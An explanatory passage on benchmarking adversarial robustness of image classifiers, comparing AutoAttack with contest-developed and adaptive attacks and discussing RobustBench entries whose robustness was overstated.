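*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a white-box contest with no fixed set of attacks, which differed from the NIPS 2017 contest in almost every respect. Defenders would have to publish their code so that attackers could design images for a particular model. The contest would have no closing date. The organisers would release new defenses every few weeks, and a defense would win the final prize only after going undefeated for several months.

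Attackers could also submit any image, with no perturbation budget. This makes judging slower, because there is no original photograph to supply the correct label and people have to decide what each image shows. Under the proposal, a single confident mistake counts as a defeat, which is much stricter than scoring by an average or median.

In 2021, Alibaba Group and Tsinghua University held White-box Adversarial Attacks on Defense Models, a contest at the computer vision conference CVPR. Contestants had access to the defended models they wrote attacks for. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an entry called A³ and compares it with AutoAttack. On one large, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, A³ reduced accuracy to 65.78%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 65.88%. A³ used about an eleventh as many runs of the network and a sixth as many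 gradient computations. On four similar networks, accuracy was again lower under A³ than under AutoAttack, by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

The contest method was much faster but only slightly stronger. This suggests that AutoAttack is reliable, at least for ordinary adversarially trained networks, where a different attack with full access found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed.

### What a fixed suite misses

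Relying on AutoAttack alone is harder to justify for defenses with unusual components. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Wieland Brendel, one of the AVC's organisers, was a co-author. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that researchers cannot automate adaptive attacks.

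RobustBench's records give some idea of how often the problem arises. For 82 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack still gives the lowest known robust accuracy. For another 12, a different attack has lowered it by less than 0.4 points. The table lists the remaining four.

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network without the added component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
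| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

In the first three cases, someone had added a component to an adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack measured an improvement. Under a better attack, the modified network was slightly less robust than the original. RobustBench lists the same pattern for MeanSparse on CIFAR-100, where the modified network's robust accuracy is 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack, compared with 42.66% for the original network.

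The attack on MeanSparse was Auto-PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation, the method that had defeated JPEG compression and bit reduction in 2018. The first MeanSparse model would lead the CIFAR-10 board by its AutoAttack score, but it is second. MeanSparse also has the highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet, but its lower figures on the CIFAR boards give good reason to doubt that the component adds any robustness on ImageNet either.

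The attack on the neural ODE model was a transfer attack, a method that contestants used in 2017 because they had no access to their targets. The attacker ran Auto-PGD on the original network and gave the resulting images to the modified one. This lowered accuracy by seven points more than AutoAttack did using the modified network's own gradients, and the model fell from fifth place to 16th.

Researchers do not always run AutoAttack in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and reduces the steps from 100 to 40 to save computation. This raises its accuracies by about half a percentage point compared with RobustBench, which is more than many gaps between neighbouring entries. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that different implementations and uneven computing budgets can also distort such tests.

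AutoAttack also tests only the kind of change that its budget allows. In an example from the project's documentation, an ordinary network correctly labels 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks score between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training improves average accuracy across all the types of corruption in that data set, but a high rank for robustness to small pixel changes is little evidence of accuracy in fog.

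Contests can produce attacks that nobody running a benchmark would have thought to include. When the CAAD 2018 winners rescored TSAIL's defense, the two most effective attacks were iwiwi's attack network and toshi-k's smoothed gradients. Both came from teams that had no access to that defense and were trying to beat other entrants. Attacks chosen beforehand for a benchmark are not developed under that competition. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice and combination of attacks, but still starts from AutoAttack's components.

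RobustBench partly fills this gap by inviting outside attackers, and all four large corrections on its CIFAR-10 board came from attacks beyond the standard AutoAttack run. But it sets no deadline and offers no prize, so if no one has reported a lower figure for an entry, it is unclear whether a determined expert has tried to break it.
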